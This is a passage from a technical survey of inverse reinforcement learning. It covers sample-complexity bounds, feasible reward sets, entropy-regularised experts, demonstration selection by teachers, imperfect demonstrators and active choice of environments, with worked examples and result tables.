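Suppose an action leads to 100 states with equal probability, and the learner has tried it 10,000 times. For one fixed V with values between −1 and 1, the average of V over the observed next states is typically within 0.01 of its true average, because the errors in the estimated probabilities mostly cancel. Each estimated probability is off by about 0.0008 on average. The worst-case V is 1 wherever the estimated probability is too high and −1 wherever it is too low, so the errors across the 100 states add up to about 0.08. Reducing this to 0.01 takes about 64 times as many samples, and this factor grows in proportion to the number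 of possible next states.

The lower bound uses the same construction. The expert's action leads to all next states with equal probability. Every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner has to find out which half is which. The log(1/δ) term comes from a simpler problem, in which one of the A actions leads to a good state slightly more often than the rest and the learner must identify that action with high confidence.

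Earlier analyses lack the extra factor because they measure accuracy against one reference reward instead of all of them. Metelli and colleagues report that a similar sampling method needs on the order of γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions under that weaker criterion.

Knowing more about the environment should also remove most of the extra factor. Each move on the grid has at most four possible outcomes. If the learner knew in advance which outcomes were possible, it would have to estimate four probabilities instead of 16,384, and the same calculation would give about 4 × 10¹³ transitions for uniform sampling instead of 9 × 10¹⁶.

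Requiring the reward to depend only on the state, as in much of the older work, can make the problem harder. In one of the paper's examples, the expert's action leads to a state s₊ slightly more than half the time and otherwise to s₋, while the alternative leads to each half the time. The expert must then like s₊ at least as much as s₋. If the estimated probability is slightly below one half, the estimated preference reverses, and however small the error, the estimated set of rewards is at a distance of at least 1 from the true one. Letting the reward also depend on the action avoids this, since a small bonus for the expert's action makes up for the error. Komanduru and Honorio's separability condition handles the same problem by excluding environments in which the actions differ too little.

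### Fixed recordings and large state spaces

If the learner can only run episodes from the beginning, as a real robot must, it may rarely reach some states, so no method can guarantee an accurate reward in every state. Metelli and colleagues suggest averaging the error over the states a policy visits, using the policy that makes this average largest. They leave open whether small errors in the transition probabilities still lead to small errors in the feasible set under this measure.

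With a fixed set of recordings, some uncertainty never goes away. In the two-state example, the expert switches to state 2 and stays there, so no recording shows what the other action does in either state. If it leads to state 1, the expert's behaviour implies that R₂ ≥ R₁, but if it leads to state 2, as the expert's action does, the behaviour does not constrain the rewards. Only rewards with R₂ ≥ R₁ therefore fit under every possible outcome, while all rewards fit under at least one. More recordings of the same expert would not narrow the gap between these two sets.

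Theoretical work on fixed data therefore changes what is estimated or makes assumptions about the data. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) mentions two such analyses from 2024. Lei Zhao, Mengdi Wang and Yu Bai estimate a counterpart of the feasible set, assuming the data cover the relevant states and actions. Filippo Lazzati, Mirco Mutti and Alberto Maria Metelli define a solution pessimistically to account for what the data leave unknown.

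Large state spaces are a separate problem, since a bound that grows with S² is hopeless for a robot arm with 4.4 × 10¹² states. Reinforcement learning theory often assumes a linear decision process, in which a short list of features determines both the transition probabilities and the rewards. In a second paper in 2024, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli showed that even this assumption does not make the feasible set efficient to estimate when there are many states. They proposed evaluating individual rewards instead, by how much value the expert loses under each:

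shortfall(r) = value of the best policy under r − value of the expert under r.

They call a reward more compatible with the demonstrations when this shortfall is smaller. The feasible set contains the rewards with a shortfall of zero. In the nine-cell grid, the expert's walk is worth 6.561 + 0.81c, and moving in and out of the centre forever is worth 4.263c. The shortfall is 0.35 for c = 2 and 3.8 for c = 3. Neither reward is feasible, but c = 2 explains the behaviour almost as well as a feasible reward would.

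The expert's value under a given reward can be estimated by averaging over recorded trajectories. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 trajectories are enough to estimate it to within 0.05 in the rescaled units with 95% confidence, whatever the number of states. Estimating the best policy's value requires exploring the environment and solving a forward problem. In a linear decision process, the number of samples needed for exploration depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A 2025 paper by the same three researchers extends the method to suboptimal experts and fixed data. Their approach avoids computing the set, but the user must solve a forward problem for every reward they want to check.

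### Faster rates with an entropy-regularised expert

Maximum-entropy methods minimise the loss obtained by adding the entropy bonus to both values in the shortfall. For linear rewards and a known environment, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the excess loss falls as 1/n, where n is the number of expert trajectories. Earlier results gave a bound of order 1/√n. The trajectories affect the loss only through the expert's average feature totals, which have an error of order 1/√n, and this leads to an error of the same order in the weights. Near the minimum, the excess loss is proportional to the square of the error in the weights, which gives the 1/n rate.

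The simplest case has one state and two actions, with an entropy weight of 1. The reward is w for the first action and zero for the second, so the expert takes the first with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w = 1.39, p is 0.8. After 400 observations, the standard error is 0.02 for the estimate of p and 0.125 for the estimate of w. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learned distribution is from the expert's, is about 1/(2 × 400) = 0.00125. With 1,600 observations, both standard errors halve and the divergence falls to a quarter of its previous value.

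When the rewards can represent the expert and moves always succeed, the average divergence for d features and n trajectories approaches d/(2n). With 64 features, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 3,200 trajectories. The paper also proves that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the squared error in the weights in this setting.

The bound on the weights accounts for how much each error affects behaviour. If the expert takes the first action 99% of the time, 400 observations give w a standard error of 0.5, four times as large as before, but the divergence is the same because w now has little effect on behaviour. A user who needs the reward itself may care about the larger error. The value lost under a different reward can also fall more slowly than the divergence. If a user values the first action at 1 and the second at 0, the loss in the example is the error in p, which shrinks as 1/√n.

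The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and that every change in the weights changes the behaviour, so on the grid the user must again drop one of the 64 region features. The recordings need not cover every state. The rate applies only once n exceeds a threshold, which is higher when some change in the weights barely affects behaviour.

Random transitions can also increase the number of recordings needed, because they add noise to the feature totals. A driver who happens to meet a red light has different totals from one who doesn't, although both drive in the same way. Fitting the probabilities of the expert's actions directly should avoid this noise, but the resulting problem is generally non-convex when transitions are random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether any computationally practical method can use the data optimally.

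A classifier's error also falls as d/n if the logarithms of the expert's action probabilities are linear in d features, apart from normalisation. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs less data than the classifier when the reward is simple and the policy is complicated, and more when the policy is simple but no simple reward explains it.

### Learning a reward from one long recording

The results so far assume separate, independent trajectories. Belomestny and colleagues instead analyse a single recording of N steps by an entropy-regularised expert. Consecutive steps resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. The analysis assumes that the influence of the starting point fades at a steady rate, and its bound depends on N divided by the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps that influence takes to fade. With a mixing time of 100, a million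 steps are equivalent to about 10,000 independent ones.

The method first fits a policy to the recording by maximum likelihood. Like GenPQR, it then uses the policy's logarithm as a starting reward, here multiplied by the entropy weight. From all the rewards related to this one by potential shaping, it chooses the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the expert visits.

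In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, where the expert moves to state 2 with probability 0.8 from either state, the smallest reward is:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | −1.16 | −0.40 |
| State 2 | 0.29 | −0.47 |

A reward of 1.54 for being in state 2 produces the same behaviour. The smallest reward is unique, so we can ask how fast an estimate approaches it, but the expert may have been acting on a different reward.

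If a policy class with a fixed number of parameters contains the expert's policy, the squared error of the reward falls as 1/N with the number of samples N, apart from logarithmic factors. This result requires every policy in the class to give each action a probability of at least α. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, because errors count most in the states the expert visits most often.

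Without a fixed set of parameters, the rate depends on how smoothly the action values vary with the state. If a state consists of d continuous quantities and the values have about b bounded derivatives, the squared error falls as N to the power −2b/(2b + d), again apart from logarithms. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this exponent. For b = 2, the cost of a tenfold reduction in squared error is:

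| Quantities in the state | Increase in the length of the recording |
|---|---|
| 2 | 32 times |
| 6 | 316 times |
| 20 | 1,000,000 times |

The number of samples the method needs therefore does not depend directly on the number of states, but it still depends heavily on the number of quantities in each state.

Finding the smallest reward exactly requires the transition probabilities and the long-run share of time that the expert spends in each state. When neither is known, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the unknown functions by combinations of p basis functions and estimate the coefficients from a second, independent recording of the same length. Their method makes one update per observed transition, in time proportional to p times the number of actions, and never solves a forward problem. The approximation error shrinks as p grows, but the constants in the other error terms increase.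 One of these terms multiplies the error in the estimated policy by 1/(1−γ)⁴, which is 100 million when γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use for long horizons unless the recording is extremely long.

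## Demonstrations of differing complexity, quality and information

The trajectory bounds in the previous section treat every recording as a random draw from the same expert, so only the number of recordings matters. Real recordings differ in length, in how much reward the demonstrator loses through mistakes, and in how much information they carry, meaning how far they narrow the set of rewards that fit. The policy behind them can also be simple or complex, which the theory measures by how many candidate policies or rewards a learner has to tell apart.

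### Length and information

Suppose an observer of the nine-cell grid knows that the top right corner has a reward of 1, that the centre's reward c lies between −10 and 10, and that all other rewards are zero. One recording shows the agent standing in the corner for 1,000 steps. If c were above 2.11, the agent would do better to walk to the centre and step in and out of it forever, so c is at most 2.11. The first step is enough to establish this limit, so the other 999 provide no further information about c.

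Another recording shows the four-move walk from the bottom left through the centre to the corner. As before, it limits c to between 0 and 1.9. The long recording leaves 61% of the original range and the short one leaves 9.5%.

Repetition is more useful if the expert is entropy-regularised, because each further choice in the same state improves the estimate of the expert's action probabilities. Even then, the observer learns only about choices the expert had to make.

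### Simple rewards and complicated policies

A common argument for inverse reinforcement learning is that it needs fewer demonstrations than copying the expert's actions, because a reward is simpler than the policy it produces. If the expert on the 128 × 128 grid is heading for one unknown cell, there are 16,384 candidate rewards. The natural logarithm of that number is 9.7, while the natural logarithm of the number of deterministic policies is 22,713. Once the learner has found the goal, it can compute every move by solving a forward problem.

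*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument in a setting with no transitions. The learner sees a series of questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator. An unknown reward scores each answer, in the simplest case 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. A question may have millions of correct answers, such as differently worded proofs, and the learner needs to give only one.

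Researchers usually assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited class. This assumption is strong here because a demonstrator who knows two correct answers can alternate between them in any proportion, so a single reward has infinitely many optimal policies. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a limited class R, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

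If the demonstrator is optimal, assuming that the reward is on a known list is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator's policy is on an equally long list. Each candidate policy defines a reward that counts an answer as correct if the policy ever gives it, so any list of policies can be turned into an equally long list of rewards. A learner that satisfies the reward defined by the demonstrator's policy gives only answers that the demonstrator might have given, which are all correct because the demonstrator is optimal.

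### Where maximum likelihood fails

Suppose a question has 20 possible answers, and there are two candidate rewards. The true reward accepts answer A and ten others. The false reward accepts A and the remaining nine answers, all of which are wrong. The demonstrator always answers A.

Maximum likelihood requires a policy for each reward, and a natural choice is to pick uniformly among the answers that reward accepts. The policy for the true reward then gives A with probability 1/11, and the policy for the false one with probability 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false reward regardless of the number of demonstrations, and the resulting policy is right one time in ten. Joshi and colleagues prove that with enough possible answers, the success rate can be arbitrarily close to zero.

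Allowing every policy that is optimal for some candidate reward does not help. Suppose only the answer 0 is correct for every question under one reward, while both 0 and 1 are correct under the other. If the first reward is the true one, every demonstration gives the answer 0, which is consistent with both rewards. A maximum-likelihood policy may still wrongly answer 1 on a question it has not seen, because that answer does not change the likelihood of the demonstrations.

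### Learning without identifying the reward

Joshi and colleagues' algorithm gives each candidate reward a weight of 1 and then repeats these steps:

1. Answer the question with whichever answer has the largest total weight of rewards that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer and discard every reward that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every remaining reward that rejects the learner's own answer.

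In both examples above, the learner gives the demonstrated answer, because both rewards accept it. The learner does not need to find out which reward is true.

The learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. At least as much weight supported the learner's answer as the demonstrator's, so step 2 discards at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total never rises above |R|. The true reward is never discarded, and each mistake doubles its weight. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed |R|. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, although it cannot tell when it has made one.

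For m randomly drawn questions and an optimal demonstrator, a version of the algorithm falls short of the demonstrator by at most

(16 ln|R| + 12 ln(2/δ))/m

with probability 1 − δ. A million candidates and δ = 0.05 require about 5,300 demonstrations for a shortfall of 0.05. If the demonstrator may lose up to 0.1 of the available reward, the corresponding bound requires about 138,000. Joshi and colleagues note that Syed and Schapire's 2007 game against the reward, adapted to this setting, already gives a guarantee that depends on ln|R|, but with the slower 1/√m rate even for optimal demonstrators.

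The computation required grows much faster than the number of demonstrations. If a reward has 64 weights with ten possible values each, there are 10⁶⁴ candidate rewards. The bound is about 48,000 demonstrations, but a direct implementation would have to store one weight per candidate. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

Their results extend to tasks with several moves if the transitions are deterministic, because the whole sequence of moves can be treated as one answer. Step 1 then means solving a forward problem for a weighted mixture of all the remaining rewards. So the argument that rewards are simpler than policies holds for the number of demonstrations when the demonstrator is optimal and the learner only needs to perform well. It does not hold for computation, and it does not address recovering the reward itself.

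### Demonstrations that a teacher selects

Someone who already knows the reward can choose demonstrations that explain it quickly. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) describes an agent that prefers to reach its target through shaded areas. Its choice of the shaded road from one starting point makes this preference clear, while its route from another reveals nothing about it.

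To measure the difference, let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations after taking action a in state s and then following the expert. If the expert takes a, then for every other action b the weights must satisfy

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0.

This is Ng and Russell's condition for optimality, applied only to the states in the recording. Each inequality restricts the weights to a half-space whose boundary passes through zero.

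Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through a grid with two rows of three cells. The episode ends in the top left, the top middle cell is grey and the other cells are white. From the top right, the expert avoids the grey cell by going down and round through three white ones. With γ = 0.9, this means that

w(grey) ≤ (1 + 0.9² + 0.9³) w(white) = 2.539 w(white).

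Both weights are negative, so the penalty for entering a grey cell is at least 2.54 times the penalty for entering a white one. A recording that starts in the bottom right shows only that the grey penalty is at least as large as the white one, because the expert chooses between two routes of equal length from there. This leaves a 45° range of possible weight directions. Starting one cell higher adds a single move and reduces the range to 21.5°, the same range that the expert's full policy gives.

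### Choosing by volume

Cakmak and Lopes select demonstrations greedily. Their algorithm draws random weights, counts how many satisfy all the inequalities so far, and adds the demonstration that eliminates the most of them. By a standard theorem, this greedy selection eliminates at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the weights that the best set of the same size would eliminate.

On two small maps with three features, the algorithm chose starting points where two different routes were almost equally good. To perform similarly, learners given demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many demonstrations on one map and 8 times as many on the other.

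Cakmak and Lopes also asked 80 people to teach a simulated robot on these maps. A computer drew the optimal path from any cell a person clicked, so people only had to choose where to start. Five of the 40 people who received no advice gave an optimal set of demonstrations. The other 40 read a three-sentence explanation that a path is more informative when the alternatives near its start are also good, and 17 of them gave an optimal set. Average uncertainty about the reward was lower with the advice in all four tasks, but with ten people per group the difference was statistically significant in only one.

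### Choosing by set cover

Volume is sometimes a poor measure of how much remains unknown about the weights. If two actions are equally good in a state and the expert demonstrates both, the inequalities hold in both directions and confine the weights to a plane. A plane has zero volume, so the algorithm stops, even though most of the weights may still be undetermined. Random sampling also estimates volume poorly when there are many features.

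Brown and Niekum avoid volumes by listing the inequalities that the demonstrations have to establish. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Solve the forward problem for the true reward and compute μ(s, a) for every state and action.
2. List the half-spaces that the complete policy implies.
3. Remove every inequality that follows from the others, using one linear program per inequality.
4. Generate a trajectory from each starting state and record which of the remaining inequalities it establishes.
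5. Repeatedly pick the trajectory that establishes the most missing inequalities until none are missing.

The last step is a set cover problem, which means finding the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Brown and Niekum compared the two algorithms on 20 random 9 × 9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

| Selection | Demonstrations | Wrong actions after learning | Selection time |
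|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31% | 568 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 19% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 s |
| Set cover without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
| Random | 17.7 | 10% | 0 s |

The volume method stopped too early. Set cover used about as many demonstrations as random selection but left one fifteenth as many errors. Step 3 cut the number of demonstrations by three quarters and saved time.

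Brown and Niekum claim that their algorithm comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible number of demonstrations. That factor normally applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. The usual guarantee for a greedy algorithm that must cover everything is weaker, and with 20 inequalities it allows up to 3.6 times the minimum number of demonstrations.

Step 3 could require a lot of computation on larger problems. The 128 × 128 grid has up to 49,152 inequalities. If few of them were duplicates, removing the redundant ones would take tens of thousands of linear programs and on the order of 10¹⁴ multiplications, compared with 7.8 × 10⁹ for thirty rounds of an ordinary inverse method. The extra computation may still be worthwhile if each demonstration takes an hour of a surgeon's time.

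This algorithm requires the true reward, so a learner cannot use it to choose its own demonstrations. Brown and Niekum use it as a benchmark for methods in which the learner requests demonstrations from particular states. On 100 random grids, requesting demonstrations from the states with the largest plausible losses did nearly as well as the teacher's choices. Requesting them from states where the expert's action was most uncertain ended up no better than choosing at random.

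A learner that assumes a good teacher selected its demonstrations can draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations look like such a teacher's selection. In a simulated ball-sorting task, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. However, for each candidate reward it has to work out what a teacher would have shown, which adds policy evaluations and a set cover problem to the forward problem that the standard method already solves. Its conclusions would also be unfounded if the demonstrator had not chosen the demonstrations carefully.

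### Several imperfect demonstrators

The half-space inequalities assume that the expert never makes a mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* instead uses a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's return can fall below the best policy's. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator stays within their limit under that reward.

These conditions are linear once the solver treats the state values as variables. On the 128 × 128 grid, the program has 81,920 variables and 65,536 inequalities for the state values, plus one inequality for each demonstrator. Like the quadratic program for Maximum Margin Planning, it includes the forward problem.

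Demonstrations from several imperfect demonstrators can together identify a reward that none of them maximises. Suppose a route has three junctions, where turning left instead of right gains x, y and z respectively, scaled so that |x| + |y| + |z| = 1. The true values are all 1/3. Each of three demonstrators turns right at a different junction and left at the other two, and so loses 1/3, which is the declared limit on each demonstrator's loss.

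If turning right were better at the first junction by some amount a, the two demonstrators who turn left there would each lose a. These two turn in opposite directions at each of the other junctions, so one of them loses |y| at the second and one of them loses |z| at the third. Their losses would total 2a + |y| + |z| = 1 + a, but the declared limits allow only 2/3. The same argument applies to the other junctions, so no gain can be negative. Each demonstrator's own wrong turn then limits one of the gains to 1/3, and since the gains sum to 1, all three must equal 1/3.

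The limits do not have to be exact. Any common limit from 1/3 to 1/2 still rules out every reward that favours a right turn. If the limit is below 1/3, no reward fits, and if it is above 1/2, some wrong rewards fit. The demonstrators must also collectively know enough. If each turned left at only one junction, each would lose 2/3, and a reward that prefers right turns everywhere would fit. Each demonstrator would lose only 1/3 under that reward.

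The paper gives a condition under which a new demonstrator will certainly narrow the feasible set. It scales rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs. Suppose earlier demonstrators have visited N pairs. A reward of 1/N on each of these pairs and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. A new demonstrator who spends a share α of the time on other pairs loses α/N under this reward, so a declared limit on that loss below α/N rules the reward out. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.2, the limit has to be below 0.0002, which is very small, although rewards are also small in this scaling.

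Two further theorems bound how badly the truly optimal policy can do under any feasible reward. One gives a small bound when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. The other does not need a near-optimal demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward to be excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit, as in the example with three junctions.

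A constant reward is always feasible, so the method selects the feasible reward under which the demonstrators' average behaviour most outperforms a poor baseline, such as moving at random.

In the first experiment, agents crossed a 20 × 20 grid to a fixed goal. The grid's 20 portals worked as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals, ignored the rest, and supplied 100 trajectories. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

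| | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last: feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal: feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each demonstrator knew of only one shortcut portal, 19 out of 20 ignored any given portal, and the maximum entropy method reproduced this majority behaviour. The feasible-set method probably succeeded because all the demonstrators were heading for the same goal and the transition probabilities show which portals lead there.

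The second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to score arithmetic solutions that use five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The learned scores ranked the correct solution above one with at most one error 64% of the time when the model learned from one demonstrator, and 75% when it learned from all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

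Users rarely know how much their demonstrators lose, which is the main difficulty in practice. The paper suggests starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

### Choosing the environment instead of the demonstration

Some choices never arise in a given environment, however carefully a teacher selects the starting points, so changing the environment can reveal more preferences. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration from a fixed set.

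The algorithm assumes a linear reward and an entropy-regularised expert with a known degree of randomness. It measures the information an environment provides about a combination of reward weights by how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond if that combination changed. It first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment that offers the most information relative to what it has already collected.

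Suppose the learner has collected 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. Environment A would add 10 units about the first, a relative gain of 0.1, and environment B would add 1 unit about the second, a relative gain of 1. The algorithm picks B until the learner has 10 units about the second weight, at which point both relative gains are 0.1.

This selection takes little extra computation because the algorithm estimates the information from simulated trajectories and a policy evaluation, using policies it already computed while fitting the reward. A 2024 method by Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis needs a number of forward solutions in each round proportional to the round number times the number of environments. With 100 environments and 100 rounds, the total is about 505,000 forward solutions, ignoring constants.

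Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds with m trajectories each, the learned reward's loss in the worst environment of the set is at most of order

d*·d/(nm),

apart from logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions in the weights that the environments can reveal, and d* is a similar quantity that also accounts for noise in the expert's feature totals. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase, which must take up no more than half the rounds. If the learner instead keeps requesting demonstrations in each environment in turn, their analysis guarantees only a bound in which the number of environments replaces d. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for anything that none of the available environments can reveal, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

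The tests of the method used random problems with 20 states and ten environments. When all the environments gave the same information, selection made no difference. The next table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| Choice of environment | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
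| Active after a first phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| 2024 method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Across a set of 100 small mazes, active selection from the start needed 20 demonstrations to perform as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward.

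Skipping the first phase worked better in these experiments, although the guarantee depends on that phase. Villin and colleagues consider the phase's required length conservative, and it cannot be computed in advance because it depends on the unknown reward. The method also needs an optimal policy for every environment each time it fits the reward. This is easy for mazes with 49 cells, but they acknowledge that it takes a lot of computation when there are many environments.
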